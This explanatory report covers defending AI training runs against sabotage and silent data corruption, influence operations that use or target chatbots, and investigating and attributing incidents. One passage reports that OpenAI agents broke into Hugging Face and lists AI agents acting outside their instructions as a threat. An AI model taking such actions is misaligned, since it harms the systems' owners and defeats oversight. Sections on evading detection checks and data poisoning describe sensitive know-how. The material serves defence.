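A known-answer test gives a machine a calculation whose correct result the developer already knows. Meta tests its whole fleet this way every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance, and runs shorter tests alongside normal work. Standard tests can miss defective chips because many fail only with particular operations and input values. At ByteDance, such tests missed more than 60% of the defective chips. They would have missed fast16 for a similar reason.

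Replay checks machines using real training work. The developer reloads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed it with the same data, and compares the results. Healthy machines must give exactly the same results each time, so the developer has to fix the order of additions to prevent rounding from causing differences. ByteDance found that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

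After a suspicious event, ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data and compares hashes of the numbers that pass between groups of machines. Training can resume within an hour without the suspect machines, while engineers look for the faulty chip among them. Zheng and colleagues compared this system with other methods:

| Method | Defective chips found, production cases | Artificial faults found | Average delay | Added cost |
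|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stress test | 20% | Not tested | Not applicable | Separate test |
| Manufacturer's diagnostic tools | 30% | Not tested | Not applicable | Separate test |
| Loss and gradient size | 25% | 16% to 17% | 109 to 127 steps | None |
| Limits on other training statistics | 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
| Recording and comparing every number | 100% | 100% | None | Over 1,000% |

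The 100% for SDCHunter is probably too high. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 40 chips, the same number SDCHunter had found in production, so the sample may have excluded chips it missed. The 91% for artificial faults is a better guide.

Developers can also compare gradients, which are the calculated changes to the weights that would reduce the loss. In a large run, many groups of machines each calculate a gradient from different data, and the cluster averages them. Because the data differ, the gradients differ even when every machine is healthy. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest adding a spare group that repeats another group's work at each step, so that the two gradients should match. Meta describes a similar method that repeats randomly chosen steps on spare machines.

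Another option, which takes less computation, is to check each step for signs of an error and repeat the step only after an alarm. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector of this kind on two small models. The detector caught 71% of the artificial faults in one and 63% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught fewer than half of the faults that altered only 10 numbers. False alarms matter little, because each leads to only one repeated step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that repeating the latest step after an alarm effectively limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

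Hashes of the code and settings show whether every machine is running what the developer approved. They would reveal, for example, a change to the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. This check would have missed fast16, which altered programs in memory and left the stored files unchanged. Symantec recommends regularly listing the drivers loaded on each machine and flagging any that are unsigned or unfamiliar. Developers can also hash the numbers produced during training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of language models, reports that hash checks caught corruption from defective chips and exposed subtle bugs in the training software.

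Developers can use smaller runs to predict how the loss should fall, and investigate if the actual loss differs. This takes almost no extra effort but is poor at detecting small errors. When Zheng and colleagues altered a tenth of the numbers in a run by 1% or 10%, the loss initially changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Harmful sabotage must eventually worsen or delay the model, but the developer doesn't know how good the model would have been without it. Developers can partly address this by training the same small model on the main cluster and on isolated machines. A gap larger than the normal variation between runs would suggest a problem with the cluster.

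ByteDance's comparisons assume that at least one copy of the calculation is correct. If every copy has the same error, they will all agree, as the computers infected with fast16 did. In that case, Zheng and colleagues fall back on machines known to be good. To guard against sabotage, these machines should be off the cluster's network and run software that a separate team has built from reviewed code. A different make of chip would be even more independent, but it would round numbers differently, so the results would not match exactly and a small error could go unnoticed. A developer could use the same type of chip for exact comparisons and occasionally use another type to look for larger errors that all chips of the first type share.

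### The cost of replaying 1% of steps

According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, detecting errors by doing every calculation twice doubles the cost, and correcting them with a third copy triples it. Replaying a random sample is much cheaper. Suppose that a run has a million steps, that a saboteur corrupts one step in a thousand, and that the developer replays 1% of the steps on trusted machines. The chance that the 10,000 replayed steps include at least one corrupted step is

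1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

If the run costs $100 million, the replays cost about $1 million.

The developer may still find out late. It replays one step in 100 and one step in 1,000 is corrupted, so on average it finds a corrupted step once every 100,000 steps. By then a tenth of the run is over and about 100 corrupted steps have affected the weights. The developer can replay more of the earlier steps to find out when the errors began, then restart from a checkpoint saved before that.

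Rarer tampering is much easier to miss. If a saboteur corrupts only 20 steps in the whole run, the chance of replaying at least one of them falls to about 18%. All these figures assume that the saboteur cannot predict which steps the developer will replay and that the trusted machines do not share the fault.

### Sabotage of AI projects

In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of a research model, and it later sued the intern for about $1.1 million. The company said online claims of damage involving more than 8,000 chips and millions of dollars in losses were greatly exaggerated. ByteDance did not accuse any state of involvement, and the intern reportedly denied responsibility and blamed someone else.

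Google said it had seen no advanced state-backed group directly attack frontier models. This is only mildly reassuring about sabotage, because a victim that mistook an attack for a failing chip would have replaced the chip and reported nothing.

Some strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects and think this could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would threaten its rivals because it could become too powerful or lose control of the system. Spying on and sabotaging such a project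 is relatively easy, so any rival that felt threatened could disable it. Each state would expect this and hold back, even without a treaty.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage will probably become harder. Major projects will probably have much stronger security, AI systems may find and fix many of their software flaws, and better surveillance may expose covert operations. States would then have to rely on threatening missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold also objected in 2025 that states may be unable to observe how close their rivals are to superintelligence. A new training method can bring a rival much closer without any visible change to its data centres. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

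Covert sabotage also works poorly as a deterrent, because a victim that thinks its chips are failing has received no warning and has no reason to hold back. A government that expects sabotage could also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate, since large training runs suffer silent data corruption every few weeks or more often. Before blaming a rival, it should ask the developer whether the errors recur when the suspect chip runs the same steps in a clean machine.

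## Exposing covert influence operations that use or target AI models

The people behind a covert influence operation try to change opinions or politics without revealing who they are. Unlike thieves or saboteurs, they have to publish something, so some of the evidence is always public. Investigators mainly have to find out who is behind the published material.

Covert influence operations can use AI models or target them. Operators can use a model to write posts, articles and forged documents, which leaves traces in the model provider's records. They can also publish material in the hope that models will learn it in training or cite it after a web search. This leaves no trace in any customer's account, so investigators have to test the models' answers and work out where the answers came from.

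### A research centre and seven invented journalists

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators appeared to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that they used the invented name Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct researchers, who published more than 60 articles, many of them original. OpenAI believes the researchers acted in good faith and did not know who employed them. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that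 used ChatGPT* that some of these stories spread so widely that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them.

Their widest-reaching effort began in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. After a Polish report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested refusing entry to people who said they supported Bandera.

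The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write their emails to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, ran nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's work for a client, but could not identify the firm. Neither Antoniuk nor NPR quotes a reply from the Russian or Iranian government.

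Their accounts also do not explain what first drew OpenAI's attention to the two groups. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, which helped the investigators because the reports described events that OpenAI could look for in the press. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught.

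The reports were not reliable evidence by themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. That also weakens one clue to their identity, their claim to some stunts that others had already linked to Politology, a Russian network with roots in the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. The operators may belong to that network or may have falsely taken credit for its work.

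### What a provider sees and what a platform sees

A model provider sees its users' prompts and drafts and the hours they work. In August 2026 OpenAI described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. According to *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. A social media platform would have seen only the finished English posts.

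Working hours are a weaker clue to where users are. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who posed as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy but were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. Those hours also fit their cover story, because Hong Kong is in the same time zone as the mainland, as are Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. The users also wrote in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland. This is better evidence that they were based there, though a mainlander working in Hong Kong might do the same.

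A platform sees which accounts post, when they post, which devices and network addresses they share, and how many people they reach. It may also see an account's history. One Facebook page about Kenyan news had started out as "Farmtown5", which suggested that the operators had acquired it. In 2022 Meta removed a network that it linked to people associated with the US military. Much of its posting took place during US East Coast business hours rather than those of the countries it targeted. The Pentagon reportedly ordered a review of such operations.

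An AI developer's records and social media posts are much more useful together than separately. In one case, a ChatGPT user connected with Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Someone who saw only the tweets on X could have taken them for the views of six people with similar opinions, and someone who saw only OpenAI's records could have taken the user for a press officer drafting posts for one client. The matching texts connected the accounts, although OpenAI could not confirm how the tweets got from the user to X.

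Platforms can also send leads to providers. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a user who was writing articles for African news sites and pasting in Russian-language instructions from a manager. Platforms and providers can exchange account names and published texts without handing over whole private conversations.

A provider sees only how people use its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian group that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. In another case, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

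### Finding accounts that act together

Investigators often have thousands of accounts and no private records connecting them. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Diogo Pacheco and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for finding connections without such records. Analysts choose behaviour that independent people would rarely share, such as repeatedly posting near-identical text, posting within seconds of one another or linking to the same obscure pages. They then build a network by connecting each pair of accounts that share this behaviour.

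Many of the connections will be coincidences. Suppose that 10,000 accounts each post 20 different links in a week, chosen at random from 1,000 equally popular ones. Two unrelated accounts will have

20 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4

links in common on average. But there are about 50 million pairs of accounts, so roughly 23,000 pairs will have at least four links in common by chance. The expected number of pairs with at least eight is only about 0.03. An analyst who connected accounts after four shared links would build a large network of strangers, while a threshold of eight would exclude almost all of them.

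Some links are far more popular than others, and many accounts will post the same front-page story. Analysts can allow for this by randomly reassigning the links among accounts thousands of times, without changing how many links each account posted or how many times each link appeared. They then keep only the connections between accounts that are stronger than almost any in the shuffled data.

The remaining groups probably have something in common, but it may be innocent. Fans of a singer agree to post a slogan at the same minute, charities give their supporters a text to copy, and share buttons on some websites fill in the same headline for everyone. After an earthquake, thousands of people post the same link within minutes. An analyst can look for a public appeal to post the text, and repeat the analysis without the week's biggest story. The analyst can also watch what the accounts post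 next. Fans will mostly go on posting about their singer, while accounts with a single operator may all switch from German energy prices to an African election on the same day.

Near-identical text has become a less useful signal of coordination because an AI model can write the same message in many ways. Analysts can compare meanings instead of words, but this also groups together unconnected people who share an opinion. Links are harder to vary when an operation is trying to promote a particular site. Three Telegram channels posted different comments that the Rybar-linked user had generated together, and all three linked to the same article.

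It is hard to measure how well these methods work. Nobody outside an operation has a complete list of its accounts, so analysts can't tell what share they have missed.

### Why detectors of AI-written text are weak evidence

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be of limited use, because many honest people write with AI. Suppose a news site receives 100,000 comments, and an influence operation wrote 1,000 of them with AI. If 20% of the other comments come from people who used a chatbot to translate or polish their words, the detector will flag those 19,800 comments along with the operation's 1,000. Fewer than 5% of the flagged comments will be from the operation.

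Real detectors also make mistakes. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, a group that includes many people with a legitimate interest in another country's politics. Naushad UzZaman, co-founder of the security company Blackbird.AI, said in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* that reliable detectors did not exist and probably never would.

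Operators also edit what the models write. OpenAI found a Ghanaian site that published ChatGPT's version of an article with the em-dashes removed, which left the text garbled. Much of an operation's material may not come from AI. When OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

Checking facts was more productive. Articles on African news sites named their author as Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in the university library or Norway's national research database, and the author's photograph also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile. An article on the Burke Institute's site called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and an English or German writer is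 very unlikely to have used it.

### The Pravda network and the dispute over its effect

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models through the text they process. Its roughly 150 websites target 49 countries and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The French agency Viginum, which exposed the network in 2024, says an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it.

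The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and one of the network's English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. The non-profit therefore suspected that the articles were meant for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". That inference is reasonable, though a propagandist paid by volume might also publish millions of unread articles.

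In March 2025 the media-rating company NewsGuard published an audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*. It reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A later study in a Harvard journal, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of 5%.

| | NewsGuard | *LLMs grooming or data voids?* |
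|---|---|---|
| Published or tested | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13: five from NewsGuard, five on other obscure claims, three on widely debunked claims |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8% |

The two studies' results are much closer on links than on false answers, so much of the gap probably comes from how they asked and scored the questions. NewsGuard presented each claim to the chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request to produce misinformation. If chatbots produced misinformation for 70% of those requests but repeated the claim in only 15% of their other answers, the overall rate would still be 33%. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation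 if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, while the later study counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

The 5% figure is less precise than 416 answers would suggest. The researchers asked four chatbots the same 13 questions eight times each, and most chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when a question was repeated. The sample is therefore closer to 52 independent results than to 416. The study took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, so the companies had time to fix the failures the report had publicised.

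The researchers blamed "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that linked to the network were about obscure claims. If such links had been equally likely for every question, about eight of the 34 would have been about the three widely debunked claims. Most of the 34 answers treated the claim as unverified or disputed, and only four used the link to support it.

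This is good evidence that the network has not changed the chatbots' general view of the war. However, it does not rule out that the network's owners are trying to, because a propagandist's articles face the least competition in a data void. The researchers accept that people can create data voids on purpose.

Smaller tests in other languages also found some failures. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) asked five chatbots four questions containing Kremlin claims, in Latvian and Russian, and four of the chatbots cited Russian-funded or pro-Kremlin sources. Google's Gemini did best in this test, but in the English-language study it repeated false claims more often than any other chatbot. These rankings evidently depend on the language, the questions and the version of the product.

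A second NewsGuard audit, in August 2025, found false claims in 35% of chatbots' answers about the news, up from 18% a year earlier. According to Mezha, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi attributed the rise to live search, with chatbots now using whatever they found online to answer questions they had once declined.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in July that Gemini and other models had cited an outlet under EU sanctions, including for a claim that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Such examples show that failures still happen, but not how often. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, concluded that the chatbots had done surprisingly well. NPR also tested search engines' AI summaries, which Google displayed for all but three of the queries and Microsoft's Bing for fewer than half.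 When NPR showed Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That helps users, but repeating the same queries will now overstate how well Bing handles propaganda.

### Learned in training or found by search

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because it learned the claim in training or because it has just found it online. Dates often show which. One chatbot in NewsGuard's first audit cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its results two weeks later, too soon for any developer to have trained and released a model on that article, so the chatbot must have found it by searching.

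If the dates don't help, a tester can ask the same question with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search. If it persists, the model may have learned it in training, but it may also be inventing an answer or going along with the wording of the question. To check for this, the tester should also word the question neutrally and ask about similar claims that nobody has published.

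DFRLab, an American research group that studies influence operations, used a more direct test of whether a model had been trained on a particular text. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model without the extra training used to make a chatbot, the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the article almost word for word. Common Crawl, the public web archive, had saved that article at least 17 times during 2023.

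The test could not establish whether models have absorbed the Pravda network's articles, because the network published most of them after the tested model's training data ended in December 2023. Common Crawl's archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them, so a page's presence in the archive does not show that a model memorised it. A negative result doesn't rule out influence, since a model can learn a claim without memorising an article. A model that does reproduce an article might not endorse its claims when asked about them.

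The amount of material available for training has grown quickly. DFRLab counted 37 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up one page in 50,000. Their share of the pages on an obscure subject could be far higher. The experiments in which 250 documents were enough to poison a model are a poor guide here, because they taught the model to respond to a trigger phrase and did not try to change its account of events.

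The two causes need different remedies. A company can block a site from its chatbot's searches within a day. It can also display a warning when a search finds few reliable sources, or have the chatbot say it cannot confirm the claim. Material is much harder to remove once a model has learned it, so developers should filter it out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes excluding the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions, and its researchers knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this. Blocklists need constant updating because the network keeps adding domains. Blocking the network also does not block the state media and commentators it copies from.

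### Reach and persuasion

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, devised the scale in 2020.

| Operation | Sign of reach | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in Latin America | Response from a member of the European Parliament | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
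| Articles under the Godsin name | Publication on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Rybar-linked posts | Many accounts with large followings on X and Telegram | High 3 |
| International Burke Institute | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Iranian comments | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

The 5 is the highest rating OpenAI has given to an operation it has disrupted. Operations that placed material in real news outlets generally spread further than those that relied on fake accounts. Reaching readers is harder than writing the text. Of the six Rybar-linked tweets, one from an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827 followers received 57.

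None of this measures persuasion. The Polish politician may have disliked Bandera's admirers long before the hoax, and a Facebook page's 2 million followers did not all read an article about Iran. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues combined surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users with data on the posts they could have seen. During the 2016 election campaign, 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

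Propaganda can still persuade people who read it. In a 2024 experiment by Josh Goldstein and colleagues, about 24% of Americans who had read no article agreed with a set of propaganda claims, compared with 47% of those who read real propaganda articles and 44% of those who read versions written by the older model GPT-3. The researchers gave participants the articles to read, whereas people on social media scroll past most of what they see. Reading a chatbot's answer is closer to the experiment, because the user has asked for it. But few people are likely to ask about the obscure claims on which chatbots fail, and only the AI companies know how many do. The researchers who studied data voids want the companies to publish those totals.

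### When the opinion is genuine

Influence operations often promote opinions that many people already hold. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The influencer may have been sincere and not known who was behind the accounts. The staff of the Social Research Center were in a similar position.

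Suppose that 1,000 residents campaign against a new data centre because of its electricity use, and 30 fake accounts join in. Someone who calls the campaign foreign propaganda is wrong about 97% of the participants, and the fake accounts don't change whether the residents' argument about electricity is sound. Investigators should therefore name the accounts they have evidence against, rather than label the opinion as foreign. Payments, instructions and shared infrastructure are evidence that someone works for a foreign government, but agreement with its position is not.

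A careless accusation can also help the operators. According to OpenAI, the user it linked to Chinese law enforcement described filing abusive complaints against dissidents' social media accounts. A platform that removes accounts based on complaints alone could silence the operation's targets, so it should check how each account behaves before removing it and let the owner appeal.

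## Confirming, attributing and responding to a suspected operation

An alarm is a reason to investigate, though most alarms at a developer have innocent causes. Investigators have to establish what happened before they can say who was behind it. A hasty response in the first few hours can destroy evidence or warn the person responsible.

### Preserving the evidence

Suppose an alarm shows that a researcher's account has read the saved weights of an unreleased model outside any scheduled job. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, a 2020 guide by the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, warns against hasty responses such as switching off the researcher's workstation and resetting the password. Switching off a machine erases its memory, which may hold the only copy of the intruder's program. Resetting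 one password alerts the intruder and does little if the intruder has others.

Investigators start with the evidence that will disappear first. They copy the machine's memory, then its disks, and suspend the automatic deletion of logs before more early records are lost. They also record the hash of each copy and the name of everyone who handles it, so that a court can check that nobody has altered it.

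If an AI agent could have used the account, the developer should keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and its full transcripts. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

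The logs may be too long to read by hand. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator's data from an attack. It switched to an openly available model running on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A developer should set up and test such a model before an incident.

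### Keeping the inquiry from an insider

As long as the researcher is a possible suspect, very few people should know about the inquiry, perhaps the head of security, a lawyer, two analysts and an executive outside the researcher's management line. They should talk in person or use devices that do not depend on the company's network, because a dishonest administrator may be able to read emails and incident tickets. Analysts can take most of what they need from the central log store without touching the researcher's workstation. If they have to make a visible change, such as keeping logs for longer, they can make it for the whole department.

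The list can still include someone involved in the operation. By several accounts, the FBI asked Robert Hanssen in the late 1980s to study who might have betrayed its Soviet sources, though he had betrayed them himself. A developer can reduce the risk this creates by having an outside firm hold a second copy of the evidence. Keeping the list short also protects the researcher under suspicion, whose reputation may not recover from a rumour even if a faulty backup program turns out to have caused the suspicious activity.

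### Five explanations and five pieces of evidence

Investigators who settle on a suspect early tend to notice evidence that fits their theory. The FBI spent years investigating Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, for spying that Robert Hanssen had done. In 2000 it bought a file from a Russian source, which included a recording of the spy. The investigators expected to hear Kelley's voice but recognised Hanssen's.

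Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to prevent such mistakes. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Investigators list every reasonable explanation and ask how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help investigators choose between them, however alarming it looks. Heuer marked evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation and favoured the one with the least evidence against it. Investigators can include base rates if they use rough probabilities instead.

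The unusual access to weights has at least five possible explanations: a fault or honest mistake, a criminal, an employee acting alone, a state (through an intruder or a recruited employee), and an AI agent acting outside its instructions. The list includes AI agents because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirmed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

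The figures below are invented. Each evidence row gives the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation at the top of the column is true.

| | Fault or mistake | Criminal | Employee alone | State | AI agent | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimate before the evidence* | *90%* | *1.5%* | *2%* | *0.5%* | *6%* | |
| The session used the researcher's password and security key | 90% | 80% | 95% | 80% | 95% | 1.2 |
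| The reads took place at 2 a.m. | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| They matched no scheduled job | 20% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% | 4.5 |
| Someone erased the workstation's record of them | 1% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 10% | 60 |
| An unknown program on the workstation had contacted an outside server for five months | 1% | 5% | 1% | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| *Estimate after the first four* | *8%* | *26%* | *35%* | *13%* | *17%* | |
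| *Estimate after all five* | *1%* | *15%* | *4%* | *77%* | *2%* | |

The valid log-in and the late hour fit every explanation, so they barely change the estimates. The missing job is mainly evidence against a fault, and the erased record makes a fault unlikely. Only the unknown program clearly distinguishes a state operation from the other explanations.

To get the final estimates, the investigators multiply the numbers in each column. For a state this gives

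0.005 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00065.

The five columns add up to about 0.00084, and 0.00065 is 77% of that.

After four pieces of evidence, the leading explanation was an employee acting alone. The fifth raised the probability that a state was responsible from 13% to 77%, so the investigators should check it most carefully. If the program turns out to be a forgotten remote-support tool, the case against a state largely disappears. They should also look for traces of the program in the firewall's logs, which an employee imitating an outside intruder would find harder to fake than a file on a workstation.

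The multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. The starting estimates are also guesses, and if a state were five times as likely at the start, the final figure would be about 94%.

Evidence that the method improves judgement is limited. In a 2019 experiment, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and it may have made judgements less consistent. The table is still useful for showing colleagues which assumptions they disagree about.

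### What attribution rests on

Attribution, deciding who was behind an operation, draws on several kinds of evidence. Technical traces include the intruder's code, tools and mistakes. Infrastructure, such as the servers, domain names and payment accounts used in the operation, may link it to earlier ones. Targeting shows what the intruder wanted. An intruder who ignores customers' payment details and reads only training code is probably not an ordinary criminal, though a rival company might want the same files.

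The fourth kind is intelligence from people or intercepted communications, which companies rarely have. In 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the Dutch intelligence service had entered the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera in their building. The service could see the members' faces, which a victim could not have learned from its own logs.

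American intelligence agencies use three levels of confidence to describe how good the basis for a judgement is:

- High confidence generally means good information from several sources. The judgement can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough, or not well enough confirmed, for the highest level.
- Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary, poorly confirmed or of doubtful reliability.

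Confidence is different from probability. An agency can consider an explanation 70% likely but have low confidence in that estimate, meaning that one new fact could easily change it. Agencies can also have different levels of confidence in the same judgement. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. Russia denied interfering. Companies use the same confidence terms without a common definition, so a developer that publishes an attribution should define the terms it uses.

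### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, the Olympic Destroyer malware disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Security companies soon blamed North Korea, Iran or China, largely after analysing a few samples from a public malware site. CyberScoop's *Winter Olympics hack shows how advanced groups can fake attribution* reports that critics later said most of these claims lacked evidence.

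Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) was more cautious. It reported code resembling that of several unrelated groups and suggested that someone might have combined it to confuse analysts.

The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus, a group widely linked to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a Rich header to each program, a block of data that records which tools built it. The part of the malware that erased files had a Rich header identical to the one in earlier Lazarus programs, according to Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky. It also erased files in a similar way, but Kaspersky's researchers considered that only a weak link.

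Kaspersky's researchers first concluded that Lazarus was responsible. *The Olympic False Flag* describes how they then checked the malware's header by hand, because Lazarus had no apparent motive and there were inconsistencies at an affected site in South Korea. The header did not match the code it was attached to because somebody had copied it from a Lazarus program.

A calculation shows why the header had seemed so persuasive. Suppose that 90% of Lazarus's programs of this type have the header and that one unrelated program in 100,000 has it by coincidence. The match is then 90,000 times as likely if Lazarus wrote the malware as if someone else did. But if one rival operation in 50 would copy the header on purpose, the match is only 0.9 ÷ 0.02 = 45 times as likely. When a clue is easy to copy, investigators have to consider the chance of forgery as well as coincidence.

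Kaspersky also found that the attackers had used a private network service and a hosting company that it had previously seen a Russian-speaking group use. Other groups can rent the same services, and Kaspersky left the attribution open. *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence officials blamed Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. In October 2020 the British government publicly attributed the attack to Russia, and American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over this and other operations. Russia denied involvement. Some companies had publicly blamed other countries within days of the attack, while the governments took more than two and a half years to publicly accuse Russia.

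### Watching or evicting the intruder

Evicting an intruder as soon as they are discovered limits the damage, but investigators may not yet know about every stolen password and infected machine. Watching the intruder for longer can reveal these, along with what the intruder wants, but it also gives the intruder time to steal the model's weights, and nobody can undo that theft.

Clifford Stoll, who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, showed in 1986 how much monitoring an intruder can reveal. Stoll traced a 75-cent accounting error to an intruder and monitored the connection for months. When the intruder started copying sensitive files, Stoll jangled keys against the wires to imitate a bad line. Fake files about missile defence then kept the intruder connected long enough for telephone companies to trace the call to Hanover. A stranger in Pittsburgh later wrote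 to ask for documents that only the fake files mentioned, which suggested that an intelligence service had seen those files. The intruder, Markus Hess, had been working with people who sold material to the KGB.

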